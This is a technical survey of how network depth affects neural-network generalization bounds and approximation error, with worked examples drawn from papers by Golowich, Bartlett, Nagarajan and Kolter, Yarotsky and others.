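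Golowich and colleagues also have a bound without explicit dependence on depth. If the product of the Frobenius norms is limited and the product of the spectral norms is not tiny, some early layer must be close to rank 1. Replacing it with a matrix of rank exactly 1 changes the output little. The layers after it then compute a function of one number, which adds little capacity. However, this bound shrinks more slowly with the sample size m, as m^(−1/4) instead of m^(−1/2). Ignoring logarithmic factors, it improves on their depth-dependent bound only when the network has more than √m layers, or 1,000 for a million examples.

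### A bound with spectral norms

The Frobenius norm can greatly overstate the effect of a wide layer. The identity matrix of width 100 leaves its input unchanged and has spectral norm 1, but its Frobenius norm is 10. For ten such layers, the product of Frobenius norms is 10^10.

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky use spectral norms. Their theorem is for classifiers with one output per label, where the margin is the output for the correct label minus the largest other output. With inputs of length 1, the test error is at most the share of training examples with margin at most γ, plus a term that is, up to logarithmic factors and an allowance for an unlucky sample,

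(1/(γ√m)) × (product of spectral norms) × (Σ r_i^(2/3))^(3/2).

The number r_i is the sum of the lengths of the rows of A_i − M_i, divided by the spectral norm of A_i. Here A_i is layer i's matrix and M_i is a reference matrix chosen in advance. M_i = 0 is adequate for plain networks. For residual networks the identity makes sense, because r_i then measures only how far the layer is from passing its input through unchanged. In the example of ten identity matrices, the last factor is about 3,160 if M_i = 0 and zero if M_i is the identity.

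The proof replaces the infinite family of networks with a finite list, chosen so that every network in the family is close to one on the list. It approximates each layer's matrix in turn, and the error from each layer passes through all the later ones. The errors accumulate by the same formula as in the approximation proofs, with the spectral norms as Lipschitz constants, so the bound rests on the same worst-case assumption.

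The bound still depends on depth through the sum. Golowich and colleagues point out that when M_i = 0, every r_i is at least 1, so the last factor is at least d^(3/2). Even if the spectral norms multiply to 1, the guarantee becomes vacuous at around m^(1/3) layers, which is 100 layers for a million examples.

### Why the product of norms remains

A simple example shows that a proof based on Rademacher complexity cannot avoid the product of the layers' Frobenius norms if it uses only those norms. Suppose all m inputs are the same vector of length 1, and the network has one unit per layer. Its output can be +M or −M, where M is the product of the norms, so the best fit to the coin flips ε_i is M × |Σ ε_i|/m, which averages about 0.8M/√m. For ten layers of norm 2 and a million examples, the complexity is therefore at least about 0.82. The theorem of Golowich and colleagues, constants included,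 gives an upper bound of 4.8, so a better proof could lower the bound for this family by at most a factor of six.

Golowich and colleagues prove a more general lower bound, which covers a range of matrix norms and strengthens an earlier bound by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky. When only the spectral norms are limited, a further factor of √(width) is unavoidable. For more than one layer, their construction needs an activation function that does not act on each entry separately, so it does not apply directly to ReLU networks. Limiting the Frobenius norm of one layer can be enough to remove the dependence on width. *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) gives a bound that uses the Frobenius norm of the first layer and the spectral norms of the others, and for a fixed number of layers this bound does not depend on the size of the network.

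The exponential lower bound of Neyshabur and colleagues, for networks in which only the overall size of the weights is limited, depends on the same product of layer norms. If μ is the limit on the root of the sum of all squared weights in a network with d layers, the product is largest when every layer has norm μ/√d, and it then equals (μ/√d)^d. The required number of examples is at least about the square root of this maximum. For μ = 10, the maximum is 100,000 at ten layers and about 10^8 at 37 layers, but it falls back to 1 at 100 layers. The growth is exponential only as long as each layer's share of the norm stays well above 1. Neyshabur and colleagues omit this condition when they summarize the result as showing that exponential dependence on depth is unavoidable.

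All these lower bounds apply to the family of networks and don't determine how an individual network behaves. In the ten-layer network whose doublings and halvings cancel out, the product of the Frobenius norms is about 1,387. Other networks with the same norms can fit noise well, and a guarantee that depends only on norms can't distinguish this network from them. Golowich and colleagues themselves say it is "quite restrictive in practice" to assume that the product stays bounded as layers are added. The size of the guarantees for real trained networks has to be measured.

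### Capacity against fit to the training data

A guarantee on test error depends on the training error and the network's capacity, and depth could lower the first while raising the second. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2015) built an argument on this trade-off in *On the Depth of Deep Neural Networks*. They require the absolute values of the weights entering each unit to sum to at most A, and allow layers that pool up to p neighbouring values into one. For a network with L layers and ReLU activations, their capacity bound is proportional to (pA)^L. They conclude that capacity increases with depth, though the bound grows only if pA exceeds 1.

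The theorem as stated is also stronger than what its proof establishes. In the proof, each ReLU layer contributes the usual factor of 2, for a total of 2^(L−1), but the final statement omits this factor as if it were a constant. Without pooling, the omitted factor is 512 at ten layers. For fully connected networks, Golowich and colleagues later largely fixed this problem by proving a bound under the same kind of weight limit with a factor of only about √L in place of 2^(L−1).

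To assess the benefit of depth, Sun and colleagues measure the complexity of the regions a network assigns to each label, using Betti numbers, which count a region's separate pieces and its holes. For a network with d inputs, h hidden units and the S-shaped activation tanh, their upper bound on the sum of these counts grows with the number of layers L like L^(d+h). An upper bound does not show that deeper networks produce more complicated regions. Even if deeper networks could produce them, they might not fit the training data better, because training would still have to find those regions.

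They infer that, when the number of hidden units is limited, test error should first fall and then rise with depth, and they report this pattern on several datasets. The observed pattern is stronger evidence than the derivation, which compares two upper bounds. They also suggest adding a penalty for small margins to the training objective to get the benefit of depth without the extra layers, and report significantly better test results with it.

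### Guarantees that worsen slowly or improve

Some theorems avoid exponential growth by restricting the family more tightly than a limit on each layer's norm does. For instance, the complexity bounds in *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) usually have an explicit dependence on depth that is at most linear, up to logarithmic factors.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification*, restrict the family to networks that training can reach. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly changes the weights a little in the direction that reduces the training error. In a very wide network with random initial weights, small changes are enough to fit the data. Close to the starting point, the output depends almost linearly on the weights, so the network acts like a linear model with fixed features. Suppose that such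 a linear model can separate the two classes with margin γ. Then, for L hidden layers (depth L + 1) and inputs of length 1, the expected loss on new inputs is at most of order

L^6/(mγ²),

up to logarithmic factors. Li and colleagues list an earlier result of this type, for smooth activation functions, that grows exponentially with L. They avoid this by proving that near the random starting point the network's Lipschitz constant is at most of order L², again up to logarithms, which is far below the product of the layers' norms.

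The theorem requires a width of at least order L^16/γ^8. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a network with ten hidden layers and γ = 0.1 would need 10^24 units per layer, and the bound would fall below 1 only with more than about 10^8 examples. The margin γ is defined using the network's features at the start of training, so it may also change with depth. Because the weights hardly move, the theorem does not cover networks whose layers learn substantially new features, which many people consider the purpose of having layers.

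For residual networks, Huang, Sun and Wu (2026), in *On Compatible Generalization Bounds of Deep Residual Networks*, obtain a bound whose leading term does not depend on the number of layers at all, and which falls with sample size as 1/√m. Each of their L layers computes

x + (T/L) × [Wψ(Vx + b) + c],

where ψ is the activation function, V and W are matrices, b and c are lists of constants, and T is a fixed number. A layer contains two matrices, and with the input layer the depth in the strict sense is 2L + 1. The size of all the weights has a common limit. As in the approximation proofs, corrections that shrink in proportion to 1/L keep the total stretching bounded: it is at most e^(TK) for any L if the expression in square brackets has Lipschitz constant at most K.

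The theorem depends on the factor T/L, which makes a deeper network take more, finer steps along a path of the same length. Ordinary residual layers have no such factor, so the theorem would apply to a trained ordinary residual network only if its layers' corrections happened to shrink in the same way.

A bound that improves with depth comes from Zhang, Liu and Tao (2018), in *An Information-Theoretic View for Deep Learning*. For L hidden layers (depth L + 1) they state that the average gap between test and training error is at most

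η^(L/2) × √(2σ² I(S, W)/m).

Here σ depends on the loss, and I(S, W) is the mutual information between the training set S and the trained weights W, which is how much one could infer about either from the other. The number η, which must be below 1, is the average fraction of information that remains after each layer. With η = 0.8, the factor in front is 0.33 for ten layers and 0.012 for forty. Zhang and colleagues stress that a small gap need not mean a small test error. If layers keep discarding information, the network eventually cannot fit the training data, and in the extreme case it can only guess, so its error is the same on training and new inputs.

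A more serious problem with requiring η to be below 1 is that a layer can keep all the relevant information even when its input cannot be reconstructed from its output. The paper assumes this is impossible. The relevant information is what the layer's values share with the weights of the output layer. Suppose a hidden layer drops the second of two numbers, and training then fits the output layer to the first number alone. The hidden layer has lost half its input but none of the relevant information, so its η is 1. The same holds for every hidden layer whenever training fits the output layer to the final features with the earlier layers held fixed, because the output layer then depends on the examples only through those features. The factor η^(L/2) then equals 1, and the benefit of depth disappears.

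The bound also depends less on sample size than it appears to. Zhang and colleagues argue that I(S, W) does not grow with depth because it is at most the total information in the training set. For independent examples, this total is proportional to m, which cancels the m in the denominator, so the resulting guarantee no longer improves with more data.

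## Experiments that compute these guarantees on trained networks

To test these guarantees, researchers train many networks, compute each guarantee from the final weights, and compare it with the measured gap between training and test error. Most train every network until it fits the training data almost perfectly, so the gap nearly equals the test error. Researchers also tend to drop constants and logarithms from the guarantees and call what remains a complexity measure.

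A vacuous guarantee shows only that the quantities in its formula, combined in that way, do not account for the network's success. It does not show that depth does harm. Comparing networks is more informative, because if the guarantee rises from one network to another while the error falls, the formula leaves out whatever reduced the error, and better constants will not fix that.

### How large the guarantees are

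Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks*, computed several guarantees for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. They count only the L equal-sized layers in the middle of the network. With two input layers and the output layer, the depth is L + 3. These are their results on CIFAR-10:

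| | Depth 19 | Depth 21 | Depth 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured test error | 0.266 | 0.265 | 0.265 |
| Guarantee from Frobenius norms (Neyshabur and colleagues) | 2.0 × 10^9 | 1.4 × 10^10 | 3.0 × 10^11 |
| Guarantee from spectral norms (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky) | 1.2 × 10^7 | 1.4 × 10^8 | 1.3 × 10^10 |

Adding four layers makes the spectral guarantee about a thousand times worse but barely changes the test error. However, the guarantee does not always get worse with depth. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, it fell from 4.7 million at depth 13 to 3.2 million at depth 18, because training also produces different norms at different depths.

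Older guarantees are too large partly because they treat a convolutional layer as an ordinary matrix. That matrix contains a copy of the filter for every position, so its Frobenius norm is the filter's norm times the square root of the number of positions. In *Norm-based Generalization Bounds for Sparse Neural Networks*, Galanti, Xu and colleagues prove a guarantee that uses the filter's norm instead. In one example, with 1,024 pixels and ten layers that each halve the number of positions, this improves the guarantee by a factor of about six million if brightness is spread fairly evenly over the image. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the new guarantee is close to 1 for networks of depth 4. That is far below the older guarantees but still almost uninformative, because an error rate can't exceed 1. The new guarantee also still grows exponentially with depth, though more slowly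 than the one by Golowich and colleagues.

### Guarantees that get worse with more data

More training examples should improve a guarantee, since they reduce the error. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested whether they do, using fully connected networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 on MNIST. They trained each network until it classified 99% of its m training examples correctly with a margin of at least 10. The test error fell as m^(−0.43), but the guarantee by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky and a similar one by Neyshabur and colleagues grew at least as fast as m^0.68. Both formulas divide by √m, but the product of the spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to m, and the distance between the initial and final weights grew at least as fast as m^0.4.

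The mismatch was smaller when each weight update used 32 examples (the batch size) instead of one, and in a network with a single hidden layer. Their exponents imply these changes for ten times as much data:

| Network | Guarantee multiplied by | Test error multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Depth 5, batch size 1 | at least 4.8 | 0.37 |
| Depth 5, batch size 32 | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| Depth 2, width 50,000 | 0.86 at best | 0.45 |

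Fewer layers may help because fewer norms are multiplied together. If the product of five norms grows like m, each norm grows on average like m^0.2. The product of two such norms would grow like m^0.4, which the √m in the denominator can outweigh. However, the network of depth 2 was also about fifty times as wide, so the comparison does not isolate depth. The product of spectral norms still grew like m^0.315 with squared error, where the best weights lie a finite distance away. The growth is therefore not limited to cross-entropy, the usual training objective for classifiers, which can be reduced by making outputs larger even after every answer is right.

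### Whether a uniform guarantee can work at all

Nagarajan and Kolter blame the weakness of these guarantees on the method of proof. Nearly all of them rely on uniform convergence, which bounds the gap between training and test error for every network in a family at once. Nagarajan and Kolter construct an example in which this method gives no useful guarantee, even when the family contains only the networks that training produces.

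The classifier is linear. Each input has a signal part, which determines the label, and many more noise coordinates than there are training examples. After one step of training from zero, the weights contain the correct signal plus each training example's noise multiplied by its label. Each input gets a score that is positive when the classifier's answer is right. The signal adds 4 to this score. A new input's noise adds almost nothing, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. A training example's noise adds about 32, because the weights already contain it, so the example's total score is about 36.

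Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example, while keeping the labels, changes the score to 4 − 32 = −28. The classifier then gets the whole reversed set wrong, although its test error is close to zero. The reversed set is as probable as the original. A uniform guarantee may fail on a small fraction of training sets, but these must be the same sets for every classifier, so it cannot exclude each classifier's own reversed set. It must allow for a gap of almost 1 between training and test error.

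This classifier has depth 1. In a second example, a ReLU network of depth 2 with 100,000 hidden units learned to distinguish points on two spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. Its test error fell with more data, but it misclassified every point in a set made by moving each training point to the other sphere and switching its label. So a guarantee can be vacuous for reasons unrelated to the number of layers. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that large deep networks also have decision boundaries that are simple overall but have tiny irregularities near the training examples.

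The argument covers only guarantees that bound the gap in both directions, and it leaves open whether uniform convergence works when training explicitly penalises large weights. In reply, Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (*In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, 2020) propose bounding the error of a simpler surrogate by uniform convergence, and then separately bounding the difference between the surrogate and the trained classifier. In the linear example, a natural surrogate is the classifier without its noise part, which gives the same answer as the full classifier on nearly all new inputs.

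Galanti and colleagues argue in their paper on convolutional networks that their guarantee is not uniform over all networks, because its value depends on the norm of the trained network and is small when that norm is small. Nagarajan and Kolter had already considered guarantees that vary from network to network, and argue that in their examples these are also vacuous for most training sets. The argument from Galanti and colleagues therefore helps only when training produces weights with a small norm.

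### Whether the guarantees rank depths correctly

A guarantee that is far too large could still be useful if it were larger for networks with larger gaps. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested about 40 measures for this property in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They trained 2,187 networks on CIFAR-10, one for every combination of three values for each of seven settings. Repeats and a second dataset, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), brought the total to more than 10,000. The networks had two, four or eight blocks of three convolutional layers, plus an output layer, for depths of 7, 13 and 25.

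To score a measure on depth, they compared pairs of networks that differed only in depth. The score is the share of pairs that the measure ranks correctly minus the share it ranks incorrectly, so it runs from −1 (every pair wrong) to 1 (every pair right).

| Measure | Score for changes of depth, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Assume that the deeper network has the smaller gap | 0.909 |
| VC-dimension bound | −0.909 |
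| Product of Frobenius norms | −0.909 |
| Product of spectral norms | −0.909 |
| Depth × geometric mean of the squared spectral norms | 0.909 |
| Path norm | 0.934 |

The deeper network had the smaller gap in about 95% of the pairs. The products of norms ranked the networks almost exactly backwards, just as a plain count of layers would. The problem comes from multiplying the spectral norms, because the same norms score 0.909 when the formula uses their geometric mean. But that score is weak evidence for the geometric mean, since anything that reliably shrinks with depth would get the same score, and this measure scores −0.722 for changes of learning rate (the size of the training steps). The path norm, which adds up the products of squared weights along all paths from input to output, is more credible because it also scored above zero for most other settings.

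These experiments are weaker evidence that depth itself reduces the gap. Every block begins with a filter three pixels wide that halves the resolution. By this specification, a unit depends on a 7 × 7 patch of the 32 × 32 image after two blocks, and on a 31 × 31 patch after four. The shallowest networks could therefore only average outputs computed from small patches. Some of the deeper networks' advantage may come from using more of the image at once.

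*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) argues against using average scores, because a good theory should not fail badly in some settings and make up for it in others. The researchers trained 10,000 networks with two to six blocks, again of three convolutional layers each, and evaluated 24 measures on about 1.6 million pairs, excluding differences too small to distinguish from noise. Every measure had at least one setting in which it always predicted the wrong direction. When only depth changed, many measures failed in most settings, and on CIFAR-10 none did much better than chance on average.

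A few measures based on PAC-Bayes theory gave the best results for depth. This theory considers randomly chosen networks near the trained one instead of the trained network alone, and it gives a better guarantee if large random changes to the weights don't spoil the fit to the training data. One such measure predicted the effect of going from three to four blocks well, but failed completely from four to five. Nearly all its failures were on CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfitted heavily.

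Dziugaite and colleagues also found that measures based on Frobenius norms sometimes grew with the size of the training set, mostly in their shallowest and narrowest networks. This goes against the pattern in Nagarajan and Kolter's experiments, so fewer layers don't always make a guarantee behave better. The two large comparisons disagree on how well some measures handle depth, perhaps because most of Jiang and colleagues' networks used dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, while Dziugaite and colleagues' networks did not. Dziugaite and colleagues left out residual connections because it was unclear whether many of the bounds apply to them.

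Galanti and colleagues instead attribute the poor rankings to cross-entropy, which inflates the norms once a network fits its data. This may be partly right, especially for settings such as the learning rate. It is unlikely to explain the result for depth, because their own guarantee still grew exponentially with depth in networks trained with squared error and a penalty on large weights.

### A guarantee based on where the classes separate

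If the later layers of a deep network add little, a guarantee might count only the layers that matter. In the paper on depth minimisation, Galanti and colleagues average the outputs of a layer over the training examples of each class, and then assign every example to the class with the nearest average. The effective depth is the lowest layer at which this rule makes almost no mistakes on the training set. (Studies of language models use other definitions.)

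In networks with eight or more middle layers trained on CIFAR-10, the classes became separated at about the eighth layer and stayed separated, however many layers followed. Training with wrong labels moved this point to a later layer. With the rule allowed an error rate of 1%, a network with ten middle layers trained on MNIST had an effective depth of 5 when the labels were correct and 10 when 2% of them were random.

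The guarantee compares a trained network's effective depth with the depth needed to fit partly wrong labels. Suppose a network trained on one half of the data has effective depth 5 and misclassifies a fraction p of the other half. Then five layers are enough to fit the first half together with the network's own predictions on the second half, a fraction p of which are wrong. If fitting that many wrong labels requires more than five layers, the error must be below p. On CIFAR-10, the bounds were 0.66, 0.66 and 0.53 at depths 19, 21 and 23, compared with a test error of about 0.265. On MNIST, the bound was 0.1 at all three depths, compared with a test error of 0.0075.

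Only these bounds fall below 1 in the comparison, but they depend on strong assumptions. The network's mistakes must look like random wrong labels, which is doubtful if it mainly confuses cats with dogs. The theorem also requires knowing the smallest depth at which some choice of weights fits the corrupted data, and a failed training run does not prove that no such weights exist. A separation point that stops rising also explains at most why extra layers do no harm, not why they help.

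### Compression guarantees and language models

The guarantees that give informative values for much larger networks count bits. Fix a code before seeing the data. If the trained network has a description of b bits in that code, then with probability at least 1 − δ

test error ≤ training error + √((b ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2m)).

For a million training examples and δ = 0.01, the error bound is the training error plus 0.06 if the network's description takes 10,000 bits, and the training error plus 0.59 if it takes a million. The bound has no term that multiplies across layers. An extra layer lengthens the description by the bits needed to describe that layer, and by almost nothing if it is nearly a copy of another layer.

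Nagarajan and Kolter list early compression and PAC-Bayes guarantees that were informative on MNIST and ImageNet, but point out that these hold for a compressed or randomised version of the network, not the original. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to language models with nearly a billion weights by restricting training to changes with a very short description. Larger models had better guarantees because they could be compressed further for the same quality of prediction. The larger models were both wider and deeper, so this result does not isolate the effect of depth.

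A follow-up by Lotfi and other colleagues, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), counts tokens instead of documents as examples. This gives so many more examples that milder compression is enough for an informative guarantee on a version of LLaMA2-70B, which has 70 billion weights. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025), Finzi and colleagues split the gap into contributions from the number of weights per training token, the variability of the loss, and the error from storing weights at limited precision. If the number of weights and the amount of data grow in proportion, the first contribution stays constant and the other two shrink. The number of layers does not appear separately in this analysis, so a deep model and a wide one get the same guarantee if they match on these three quantities and on training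 loss.

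## Proofs that added layers reduce approximation error

The bounds so far limit how much accuracy a deep network can lose, but other proofs show that added layers can reduce approximation error. These proofs construct a deep network explicitly and compare its error with the lowest error shallower networks can achieve. Many of them build on Yarotsky (2016). *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks* constructs a small ReLU network that approximates the square of a number, then uses it to build the rest of the approximation.

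### Squaring a number

The basic component is the tent function g, which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/2 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Two ReLU units compute it on [0, 1]: g(x) = 2 max(0, x) − 4 max(0, x − 1/2). As x goes from 0 to 1/2, g(x) rises from 0 to 1, so g(g(x)) traces a whole tent. As x goes from 1/2 to 1, g(x) falls from 1 to 0, and g(g(x)) traces a second tent. Each further composition doubles the number of tents, so the k-fold composition g_k is a sawtooth with 2^(k−1) teeth. Matus Telgarsky had already used this function to prove that shallow networks cannot match deep ones.

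To approximate x², start with the straight line x. It is correct at 0 and 1 and too high by 1/4 in the middle. Subtracting g₁(x)/4 corrects the midpoint and leaves two straight pieces, each too high by 1/16 at its own midpoint. Subtracting g₂(x)/16 corrects both of these at once, and so on. After m steps the network computes

f_m(x) = x − g₁(x)/4 − g₂(x)/16 − … − g_m(x)/4^m.

This approximation agrees with x² at 2^m + 1 evenly spaced points, and its largest error is 2^(−2m−2), or about 0.00024 for m = 5. At x = 0.3, the first five approximations are 0.15, 0.1, 0.0938, 0.0906 and 0.0902, and the exact value is 0.09. The method relies on a special property of x². Pieces of equal length all have the same error at their midpoints, so one sawtooth can correct them all.

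With m hidden layers of two units each, and an output unit that reads all of them, the deep network needs 2m units. One hidden layer of U units can produce at most U + 1 straight pieces, and Yarotsky shows that P pieces leave an error of at least 1/(8P²). The two counts compare as follows:

| Compositions m | Largest error | Units in the deep network | Minimum units with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
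| 2 | 0.016 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.00024 | 10 | 22 |
| 10 | 2.4 × 10^−7 | 20 | 724 |
| 20 | 2.3 × 10^−13 | 40 | about 741,000 |

Networks with h hidden layers lie in between. To approximate any nonlinear function with continuous second derivatives to error ε, they need at least on the order of ε^(−1/(2h)) units. (Yarotsky counts the input as a layer, so his depth 3 is depth 2 here.) Ignoring constants, the lower bound for an error of 10^−6 is 1,000 units with one hidden layer and 10 with three. Unless the required error is extremely small, this bound allows most of the gain to come from the first few added layers.

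### From squares to smooth functions

Multiplication can be reduced to squaring, because xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2. A multiplication network can therefore be built from three squaring networks side by side, and it reaches error ε with on the order of log(1/ε) layers and units. Chaining these multiplications makes it possible to approximate polynomials.

Yarotsky uses three steps to approximate any target function on the d-dimensional unit cube whose partial derivatives up to order s are at most 1 in absolute value.

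1. Lay a grid over the cube with r steps along each side, and centre a bump function on every grid point. Each bump is a product of d piecewise linear functions, one per variable, and the bumps sum to 1 everywhere.
2. Around each grid point, replace the target by its Taylor polynomial of degree s − 1, which uses the target's value and derivatives at that point. Multiply each polynomial by its bump and add up the results. The error is at most (2^d d^s/s!) × r^(−s).
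3. Compute all these products with multiplication networks. They output exactly 0 when one factor is 0, so bumps far from the input contribute no error. At most 2^d bumps are nonzero at any input, and the multiplication errors do not pile up over the whole grid.

The resulting network has depth at most c(ln(1/ε) + 1) and at most cε^(−d/s)(ln(1/ε) + 1) weights, where c depends on d and s. To approximate a function of four variables with two derivatives to within an error of 0.1, the proof uses 52⁴ bumps, about 7.3 million.

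The deep ReLU network is therefore no more efficient than one hidden layer with a smooth activation function, which needs only about ε^(−d/s) units. Yarotsky interprets this to mean that depth makes up for the crudeness of ReLU. The deep network has a proved advantage over ReLU networks with a fixed number h of hidden layers only when s > 2hd. With four variables, this requires the target to have more than 8 derivatives when h = 1 and more than 24 when h = 3.

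Yarotsky also proves that an architecture of any depth needs at least about ε^(−d/(2s)) weights to approximate this whole class of targets. He considers about ε^(−d/s) small, separate bumps in the cube, each either present or absent. Every such pattern is a target in the class, so a network that can approximate them all can also give that many points any combination of labels. This means its VC dimension is at least ε^(−d/s), up to a constant. Since the VC dimension of a ReLU network with W weights is at most of order W², depth can at best halve the exponent, and the curse of dimensionality remains.

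### Rates in width and depth together

Later constructions reach the halved exponent. Lu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Network Approximation for Smooth Functions*, give the rate for width and depth separately. Ignoring constants, a ReLU network of width N log N and depth L log L can approximate any target in the class with an error of order

(NL)^(−2s/d).

They also prove a lower bound that matches this upper bound up to logarithmic factors. So for the hardest targets in the class, adding layers reduces the smallest possible error itself, not just the upper bound on it.

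With s = 2 and d = 4 the error is of order 1/(NL), so doubling either the width N or the depth L halves the bound. A fully connected network has about N²L weights, so doubling the width quadruples the number of weights, while doubling the depth only doubles it. With sixteen times as many weights, the network can be 4 times as wide, which divides the bound by 4, or 16 times as deep, which divides it by 16.

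The constants in the theorem are very large. For s = 2 and d = 4, the smallest network it covers has a width of about 1.6 million and a depth of 440, and the factor in front of the rate is 440,640. A network that always outputs 0 already has an error no larger than the norm by which the theorem measures the target, so the bound is informative only when NL exceeds 440,640. For N = L, that means about 545,000 layers of 1.5 billion units each. A similar theorem by Kohler and Langer, which Mukherjee and Talukdar present, reaches the same accuracy with either a wide network or a deep one of fixed width, which is 9.3 million for the same s and d. The constants reflect convenient proofs and may be far from the best possible, but as they stand, these theorems show that error shrinks as networks grow without giving a useful error estimate for a network of practical size.

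### Many values in one weight

The faster rate comes from storing many values of the target in the digits of a single weight. Yarotsky (2018) introduced this construction for continuous targets in *Optimal approximation of continuous functions by very deep ReLU networks*. Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk extended it to smoother targets.

Suppose a target of one variable has Lipschitz constant 1 and the error should be about 1/10,000. A direct method cuts the interval into 10,000 pieces and uses one weight for each. A deeper construction uses the fact that the target changes by at most 1/10,000 from one piece to the next, and records only whether it goes up, stays level or goes down. It groups the pieces into 100 blocks of 100 and writes each block's records as the digits of one number. Like the label-storing network behind the lower bound on VC dimension, the network selects the number for the block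 containing the input x and reads its digits in order, with a few layers per digit. It adds up the recorded changes until it reaches x. This takes a few hundred weights and a few hundred layers instead of 10,000 weights.

For Lipschitz targets of d variables, Yarotsky proves that a network with W weights needs at least W^(pd−1) layers, up to a logarithmic factor, to reach an error of order W^(−p) with p above 1/d. At the best possible rate, p = 2/d, the depth must grow almost in proportion to W. A width of 2d + 10 is enough to reach that rate, which is 18 units for four variables.

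Storing a hundred three-way records in one weight takes about 158 bits, but a standard 32-bit floating-point number has only 24 significant bits. Reducing the error to one millionth raises the requirement to about 1,585 bits per weight. Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk point out that any family of networks needs on the order of ε^(−d/s) bits in total to cover the class. The deep construction packs these bits into fewer weights but doesn't reduce the total number of bits. In a more extreme version, where some units compute a periodic function such as the sine, a single weight can hold all the information about the target, and the error falls like exp(−c√W). They consider this model purely theoretical, but it suggests that the number of weights is a poor measure of a network's size unless the number of digits in each weight is also given.

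*Three Quantization Regimes for ReLU Networks* (2024) proves, for a class of functions of one variable, that a network can make up for less precise weights with more layers. This is possible because a network can build a long number from short ones by shifting it and adding a digit at each layer, though the values that pass between layers must still carry all the digits. According to *When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (2026), these deeper networks keep the best possible approximation rate in terms of total memory.

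*On the Universal Approximability and Complexity Bounds of Quantized ReLU Neural Networks* (2018) shows that even two distinct weight values are enough for approximation to any accuracy. This restriction increases the number of weights by a factor of at most order log⁵(1/ε), which is about 2,000 at ε = 0.01 with natural logarithms. The comparison can only hold against networks at the slower rate, because a weight with two possible values stores a single bit.

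### Weights that vary continuously with the target

Weights that store digits must jump as the target function changes. If a very slight change in the target switches the first record in a block from "level" to "up", the stored number jumps by about a third of its range. Yarotsky (2017) proved in *Quantified advantage of discontinuous weight selection in approximations with deep neural networks* that allowing such jumps lowers the error by at least a logarithmic factor for Lipschitz functions of one variable. The 2018 construction increased this gain to a doubling of the exponent.

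The faster rate is impossible if the weights must vary continuously with the target. Ronald DeVore, Ralph Howard and Charles Micchelli proved in 1989 that W continuously chosen parameters leave a worst-case error of at least order W^(−s/d), whatever method turns the parameters into a function. Yarotsky's 2016 construction reaches this slower rate up to a logarithmic factor. Its adjustable weights are fixed multiples of the target's values and derivatives at the grid points, so they vary continuously with the target. For s = 2, d = 4 and a million weights, the slower rate gives an error of about 1/1,000 and the faster one about 1/1,000,000, ignoring constants.

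Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk expect gradient methods to have difficulty training networks whose weights jump as the target function changes. For smooth activation functions, part of this follows from the 1989 theorem. If gradient descent starts from fixed weights and runs for a fixed number of steps, its final weights depend continuously on the training values, so it cannot reach the faster rate on the whole class, however many steps it takes. The argument is incomplete for ReLU because ReLU's gradient jumps at zero.

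The theorem also applies only to the hardest target functions. Lu and colleagues note that many functions of practical interest might allow both continuous weights and the faster rate. However, *Simultaneous Neural Network Approximation for Smooth Functions* (2021) reports that no efficient algorithm was known for achieving even the slower rate, especially in high dimensions. Experiments on artificial tasks can test how close training comes to these rates.

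### Why bounds that grow with depth do not contradict these results

In the squaring network, errors can grow inside the network but have little effect on the output. The tent function has Lipschitz constant 2. If each of ten tents has an error of 0.001, the layer-by-layer formula allows an error of up to 1.023 in the tenth sawtooth, which would make that sawtooth useless on its own. But the network multiplies it by 4^(−10), or about one millionth. Over all ten sawtooths, the errors in the tents change the approximation of x² by less than 0.0007.

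The digit-reading network has no such protection. Each step multiplies the remaining digits by 3, so a small error in the stored weight grows exponentially with the number of steps. Storing the weight with extra digits, in proportion to the number of steps, is enough to offset this growth, as in the narrow networks of Vardi and colleagues.

Adding layers can worsen guarantees on estimation error while reducing approximation error. In the squaring network, the matrix between two tent layers has rows (2, −4) and (2, −4), so its Frobenius and spectral norms are both √40, or about 6.3. One more composition therefore multiplies an error bound based on the product of norms by about 6.3 and divides the approximation error by four.

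A bound on the total error has to cover both errors. Tang (2025), in *New Approximation Results and Optimal Estimation for Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks*, uses one for the network that fits n training examples best. Apart from a smaller term, its average squared error is at most of order

(WL log W log n)/n + ε²,

where ε is the approximation error. The first term grows with the depth L, and the second can shrink as the network grows. Tang rebuilds Yarotsky's construction from 2016 as a fully connected network with a width of order ε^(−d/(2s)) and a depth of order log(1/ε). Balancing the two terms gives n^(−2s/(2s+d)), which is the best possible rate up to logarithms. For s = 2 and d = 4 this is n^(−1/2), compared with n^(−1/3) from an earlier analysis whose network was wider than necessary. With a million examples and all constants ignored, the width is about 32 and the depth about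 14. The estimation term does grow with depth, but the depth only has to grow like log n, so it costs little. The result assumes that training finds the best fit.

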